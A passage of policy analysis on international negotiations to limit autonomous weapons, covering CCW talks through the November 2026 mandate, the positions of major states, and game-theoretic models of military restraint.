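A state can also leave a ban without using the weapon. Estonia's defence minister said the country had no current plans to use mines, and Finland intends to keep its mines in storage in peacetime. But Overton (2026), in *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines*, written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, warns that the size of the planned stockpile endangers civilians. A stored mine is rather like a drone with an automatic mode that is installed but switched off.

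Members of the mine-ban treaty must give six months' notice before leaving, and a state that is fighting when the notice ends remains bound until the conflict is over. The drafters wrote this rule to stop members from leaving when they most wanted to. Ukraine, while under attack, got around it by saying that it had "suspended" the treaty, though Global Rift reports that Canada, the UN and legal experts say no such option exists. A similar clause on autonomous weapons would give rivals even less protection, since an army needs time to make and lay mines but might switch off human approval overnight.

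### Is AI a harder case?

In the preliminary working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) argues that AI is harder to control than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons were. The paper compares them on eight dimensions and rates AI worst on every one. But it is about AI that approaches or exceeds human intelligence, and the results look different for the narrower question of letting weapons attack without human approval. The last column below is a rough judgment based on the evidence about such weapons.

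| Dimension | AI in general, according to Dasdan | Attack without human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Extreme | Ranges from large in missile defence to small against fixed targets |
| Civilian and military uses | Inseparable | Civilians need the software but not the weapon |
| Verification | Software is unobservable | The same problem |
| Reputation | Leading brings prestige | Mixed, with an active campaign for a ban |
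| Barriers to entry | Low | Low for small drones |
| Substitutes | None | Weapons with human approval |
| Time to act | Years | Short, since some such weapons already exist |
| Economic and military motives | Reinforce each other | Mostly military |

Dasdan calls the link between civilian and military AI the decisive barrier, because a country that stopped military AI would have to stop economic AI too. This is a strong argument against a ban on all military AI, but a much weaker one against a limit on a single use. Armies have mostly kept expanding bullets off the battlefield since 1899, even though hunters and police forces routinely fire them. Similarly, chemical companies still make chlorine, although its use as a weapon is banned.

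Dasdan also puts chemical and biological weapons in one column of the comparison and counts both as successes with observable facilities. The Soviet biological weapons programme doesn't fit that description, and elsewhere the paper cites research that found the biological convention largely ineffective. Dasdan doesn't score submarines or city bombing, so the comparison can't show which of the eight dimensions separate failures from successes.

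Its main evidence from combat is the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite earlier international talks. Dasdan reasons that if states can't govern remotely piloted drones, they will do worse with autonomous ones. But the increase didn't break any treaty, because none limited the number of drones, and a person still chose the target in most of the reported attacks. The war does show how quickly armies adopt a weapon that works, which is a good reason to doubt any limit where g and l are large.

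Scharre and Lamberth agree that states can't ban all military AI, and compare such a ban to a late-nineteenth-century pledge to fight without industry. They think limits on particular uses may be possible, especially if outsiders can see whether a state complies. Cold War treaties banned whole classes of missile because nobody could easily check which ones carried nuclear warheads. States worried about swarms that hunt people could likewise ban all small armed drones, whatever their software. Such a ban looked more realistic in 2022 than it does now, because it would take away the piloted drones that Ukraine and Russia both depend on.

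Agreements on gas and large missiles are poor models for limiting autonomy. A gas attack is unmistakable and inspectors can find a fixed missile silo, but a drone strike looks the same whether or not a person approved it. Biological weapons are a closer match, because states can hide the forbidden work in ordinary laboratories. The submarine rules are the closest match, because they left a useful weapon in service but required crews to give up part of its advantage in every attack.

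The ban on blinding lasers is the most encouraging precedent. Lasers are widespread, but the ban prohibits only one use and leaves armies a substitute. A ban on weapons that select individual people as targets could work in the same way if piloted drones worked nearly as well. Anti-personnel mines are a less encouraging precedent. A mine attacks whoever sets it off, without anyone deciding to attack at that moment. More than 120 governments agreed in 1997 to give up these mines, but the members that later left were those that expected to need them.

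## How have negotiations on autonomous weapons treated the dilemma?

Governments have been discussing limits on autonomous weapons since 2013, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty has 128 parties and five protocols, each covering one kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any party can block a decision. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to spend two years drafting an instrument on autonomous weapons, but left open whether it would be binding.

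### From questions to an instrument

Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, interviewed in Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, traces the debate over autonomous weapons to a 2013 report by the UN investigator Christof Heyns, who feared they might attack civilians automatically. The CCW's parties took up the issue the same year, and their first mandate, quoted in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, was for an informal meeting of experts. In 2016 they set up a formal group of government experts, whose task they have changed several times since.

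| Year | The agreed task |
|---|---|
| 2013 | "discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area |
| 2021 | "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "consider and formulate", by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The parties have made progress by moving from discussing questions to drafting an instrument. But the experts' 2021 mandate also included an instruction to "elaborate" something (United Nations, 2022), and five years later there is still no treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and several campaign groups already wanted treaty talks in 2021, but states agreed only to keep talking, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021).

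From 2024 to 2026 the experts met for 30 days and worked on a draft by their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. In March 2026 the number of states ready to negotiate from that draft rose from over 40 to over 70 within a week, according to the peace organisation WILPF. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September.

In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week, In den Bosch calls the report "a monumental result". The report's elements include a description of the weapons, a requirement for human judgment and control, and measures on accountability. Austria's delegate said the outcome was well below expectations because a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing*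 (2026) lists some of what Russia, the United States and others had removed, including references to the design and development of weapons, to ethics, and to predictability and traceability. The lack of a duty to make attacks traceable would make it harder to base a system of sealed approval records on this text.

### The deal of November 2026

When the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted on 29 October, 163 states called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems", according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The previous year's United Nations text had called only for a finished set of elements "with a view to future negotiations".

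The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. Nine states abstained, among them China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The 163 states that voted in favor may not all want a treaty, because an "instrument" could be a set of guidelines. Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) puts the number of states that support a treaty at 130.

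Delegates already had several timetables to choose from when the CCW's review conference opened on 16 November. The table compares these timetables with the one they adopted.

| Proposal | Timetable | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | 25 days of negotiation in 2027 | A draft protocol in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the relevant committee | 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 | A draft protocol by 2028 |
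| United States | Five years | Non-binding guidelines |
| Adopted on 21 November | Two years | An instrument with its legal status undecided |

Russia blocked the agenda before delegates could discuss any of these. It objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, join the debate. It had stalled two smaller CCW meetings the week before with the same complaint. According to *Russian bid to sideline the EU* (Løvold, 2026), Russia's conditions at those meetings were that observers speak only at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner", and that the whole segment stop if any state objected to what they said.

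Russia's grievance was mainly with the EU, which had used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Varella's *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024) reports that Russia had also forced a 2024 meeting into an informal format by objecting to observers. So Russia didn't invent the objection to stop this particular treaty, but the objection did use up time. In Deen's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026), Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, says the conference worked informally all week and never adopted an agenda.

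*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but Rauf describes the same final wording. By Thursday evening delegates had put the main parts of Schialer's proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. Supporters of a treaty then gave way in stages, first accepting an instrument with "binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol" in place of the planned "protocol", and then accepting the removal of the presumption.

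At about two on Saturday morning, the text contained a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions".

Anews reports that, under the agreed mandate, experts will develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding result was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both descriptions are accurate. No state has to accept a binding rule at the end of the two years, and turning the instrument into a CCW protocol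 would again require consensus.

### What each side expects from its rivals

The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that directly target people or have unpredictable effects, and to restrict the rest. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that users probably won't know who or what such a weapon will strike, or when and where. ICRC legal adviser Georgia Hinds doubts that the software can tell a soldier who is still fighting from one who is wounded or trying to surrender. She also told KPBS, in *Killer robots*, that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm crosses a moral line, even if the technology improves.

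In the model these are arguments for a high own cost c. The argument about surrender weakens as recognition software improves, but the moral one doesn't. A government that fully accepted the moral argument might keep human approval whatever its rivals did. It wouldn't need a treaty to protect itself, but it might still want one to restrain governments that care less. Austria also argued in September that law would prevent "a myriad of national approaches". A common rule would help states predict each other's behavior, which is most useful in a stag hunt. Supporters of a treaty therefore seem to expect most states to reciprocate restraint once the rule is clear and breaking it has serious consequences.

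Many of them give up almost nothing under this expectation, because a country with no powerful enemy and no autonomous weapons has a small g and a small l. The 163 votes are good evidence of widespread concern, but much weaker evidence of what armies that might fight each other would do.

Russia says existing humanitarian law is enough. Its delegate said in September that he saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. If a weapon makes fewer mistakes than a soldier, c may be below zero, and both sides might prefer that both automate, which would make the game Deadlock. But Russia would also have reason to praise the weapons if it simply expected a large g.

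The legal argument has some force, because armies must already distinguish soldiers from civilians, whatever weapon they use, and a commander remains responsible for launching it. But these duties add to c only if somebody can trace an unlawful attack to the person responsible. Russia also accepts human control in principle, but insists that each state decide what form it takes. A rival would learn little from such a promise, because a state could keep it with a person in the loop, a person on the loop, or a commander who approves a long mission.

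The United States prefers voluntary guidelines. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that the weekend before the conference, Secretary of State Marco Rubio warned in a speech against "quoting laws to men with swords". He was speaking about international law in general, but applied to drones, his remark implies that a rival would exploit American restraint, which is the fear that l measures. The June memorandum's claim that competitors care little about human oversight has the same implication.

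A guideline lets a state keep human approval while that suits it and drop it when a rival does. It resembles the pledge that lapses, except that nobody first has to produce evidence that the rival broke its word. A guideline is enough where restraint is the dominant strategy, and it may help two governments coordinate in a stag hunt. It can't change behaviour in a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that breaks it faces little penalty.

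### China, Ukraine and the European powers

China abstained in October, and Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations describes its position as "carefully cultivated ambiguity". In September its delegate supported developing rules within the CCW and hoped for "consensus-based negotiations", though on the next mandate rather than a treaty. Abstaining let China avoid both opposing a popular resolution and promising anything. It may be waiting to see how g develops, or may expect Russia and the United States to do the blocking for it.

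WGCU lists France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, a rewritten news report, says France was promoting a mix of binding and non-binding measures. This report is weak evidence by itself because it was published before the final deal and wrongly describes the talks as over. But both reports could be right, since France could have wanted binding bans on some weapons and guidelines for others. The overnight drafts that Løvold describes also included an instrument with both binding and non-binding measures.

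The United Kingdom was more cautious than either. At the September meeting its delegate praised the experts' report and asked for a new mandate with "broad support" that would "preserve the consensus", without calling for binding rules. A poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, found that 94 per cent of British respondents supported one. The government seems to have judged that a rule without the United States and Russia would achieve little, though its delegate didn't say so.

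Ukraine's position is less clear. It wasn't among the five states that voted no in October, but The Straits Times names only three of the nine that abstained, so Ukraine may have voted yes, abstained or not voted. It has a strong reason to support a ban, because Russian drones kill its civilians. It also has a strong reason to oppose one, because if Russia ignored the ban, Ukraine would bear all of l in a war for its survival. An unconditional treaty would be much riskier for Ukraine than for Austria, even if both governments disliked the weapons equally.

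### The consensus rule as a veto

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the strictness of an agreement runs from 0 (no new rules) to 10 (a full ban). Most states want 8, while the most reluctant wants 1 and dislikes rules that are too strict as much as rules that are too weak. It will accept anything up to 2, because 2 is no further from its ideal than 0. Under consensus, 2 is the strictest possible result even if the other 127 states all want 8, whereas a two-thirds vote could produce 8.

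If the most reluctant state wants no rules at all, nothing can pass unless blocking also hurts that state. Suppose the others would respond to a veto by writing a treaty outside the CCW, and the stigma would lower the blocking state's payoff by 3 points. If each unit of strictness lowers its payoff by 1 point, it will accept rules with a strictness of up to 3. The majority's main source of leverage is then the threat to leave the CCW.

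Russia appears to care about keeping the talks in the CCW. In September its delegate called the CCW "the best possible platform" and said that discussing the weapons elsewhere would be counterproductive. In November Russia weakened the mandate but let it pass. It may have done so because it feared a separate treaty or, more simply, because the mandate required too little of Russia to be worth blocking.

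The new mandate's two-year timetable makes the threat to leave the talks less immediate because it gives states a reason to wait, even though the chair of the experts' talks had said in March that progress was urgently needed (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*). Rauf thinks whether states start a separate process depends partly on whether the work of 2027 and 2028 produces anything. A state that wanted delay could make small concessions each year, just enough to keep the others in the talks.

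A CCW protocol binds only the states that join it, so Russia and the United States could have let the others write one and then stayed out. By blocking it, they avoid the stigma and the pressure from allies that would come with a new rule in a forum they belong to.

The convention gives the consensus rule less support than states' use of it suggests. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office says that consensus "has gradually shifted from an aspiration to a requirement". Under Article 8, a majority of parties can call a conference to negotiate a new protocol. But Article 8 also requires states to adopt a protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, which they adopted by consensus in 1980. A reluctant state could therefore claim a veto over adopting the protocol instead of over starting negotiations.

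The case for consensus is reasonable. In the model, a limit matters mainly because it changes what a state expects its rival to do. Rules could do that if the United States, Russia and China had all accepted them, but probably not if they had voted against them. The CCW banned blinding lasers by consensus in 1995, but it adopted its latest protocol in 2003. Consensus has kept the major powers in the talks for the 23 years since, but it has produced no new rule and so hasn't restrained them either.

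### A treaty without the major powers

The secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, Grete Herlofson, has urged Norway and other countries to prepare a parallel process outside the CCW, which is how the mine ban came about. If a large group of states signed a similar treaty on autonomous weapons but the United States, Russia and China stayed out, it wouldn't directly restrain the weapons that most worry those three, because each one's main rivals are among the other two. The treaty could still raise c by making automation more embarrassing, or by leading allies to refuse bases and joint operations.

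In the earlier prisoner's dilemma (g = 4, l = 5, c = 2, e = 1), stigma worth 1 point raises c to 3. Both states still automate, but this now gives each state −4 instead of −3, so the treaty makes both worse off without changing what they do. Restraint becomes the better choice for both only if the stigma exceeds 2 points for each.

The stigma created by a treaty may not affect both rivals equally. An elected government with many foreign bases has more to lose from its allies' disapproval than a government with few allies. If stigma restrained only the first government, the treaty would leave it worse off, just as a strict law passed by one state alone can. An American official who expected this would have good reason to oppose the treaty even without wanting the weapons.

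The result is much better in the stag hunt (g = 1, l = 5, c = 2, e = 1), where stigma worth 1 point for each state lowers the required chance that the rival will restrain from 2/3 to 1/3. Two governments that each saw a 50% chance of the other restraining would automate without the treaty and restrain with it, even though neither had signed it. An outside treaty is therefore most promising for weapons that the major powers fear more than they want.

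WGCU gives a modest precedent from the ban on anti-personnel mines. The United States never joined the ban, but over time it stopped deploying these mines and reduced its stockpile. Stigma may have contributed, but so may American forces' access to other weapons. In 2024, however, the United States decided to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine.

The treaty would probably do more to limit the spread of autonomous weapons than to restrain the rivalry between large armies. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute notes that criminals and armed groups could buy or build some of these weapons. Members could cut off some suppliers by banning production and sales on their territory. The treaty would still be vulnerable to withdrawal by members with a dangerous neighbour outside it, as happened with the mine ban.

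### Declarations and summits

Some governments have tried to agree on norms without a treaty. In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. These states promise, among other things, to review weapons for legality, test them properly and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration isn't binding and doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Russia and China haven't endorsed it, and most of the states that have are friends of the United States that gain little from automating against one another. The declaration may prevent accidents, which lowers c, but it does little to reassure the states most likely to fight.

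The Netherlands started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) to cover military AI in general and to include companies and researchers. Just Security lists meetings in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in February 2026, with a fourth due in Nairobi in April 2027. Russia wasn't invited, because of its invasion of Ukraine. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an expert commission advising the summits recommended keeping people responsible throughout a system's life and never letting AI authorise a nuclear strike.

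In 2026 the United States and China both declined to sign the summit's declaration. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* suggests this made other countries more hesitant, and quotes the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, saying that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma". The remark reflected a fear that a less conscientious enemy would exploit limits on one's own forces. The loss from being exploited in this way is l, and the fear of it is just as strong in a stag hunt. If the game was a prisoner's dilemma, a non-binding declaration would achieve nothing even if everyone signed. If it was a stag hunt, the two missing signatures mattered a good deal, because other governments would have taken them as a sign of those states' intentions.

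The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) suggested that states might be missing a chance to link their talks on autonomous weapons with these broader discussions. Linking them would let states trade concessions, such as a limit on one weapon for help with testing another, but it would also give a reluctant state more to object to.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, while delegates in Geneva were arguing over the mandate. Describing the result to CNBC the next day, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent first spoke of human involvement in any military decision made by AI, but then only in launching a "major military operation", according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

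China's version was more general. According to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". This account includes no rule about military decisions and does not mention major operations. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. News reports mentioned no inspections, penalties or other means of enforcement.

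Even Bessent's version would permit most of what counts as automation in the model. For example, a general who ordered a thousand drones into the air and let them choose their own targets for an hour would have been involved in launching the operation. The understanding best fits decisions where restraint is probably already the dominant strategy, such as starting a war or launching a nuclear weapon. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

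In both the understanding and the Geneva talks, the American administration accepted human involvement as an aim but avoided making it a legal duty. A private understanding with China has the advantage of needing only two governments to agree. It could help if each mainly fears that the other will automate first.

But a state that planned to automate could make the same promise. Xi's published words commit him to less than Bessent described, so China could let many weapons attack without human approval and still not break any public commitment.
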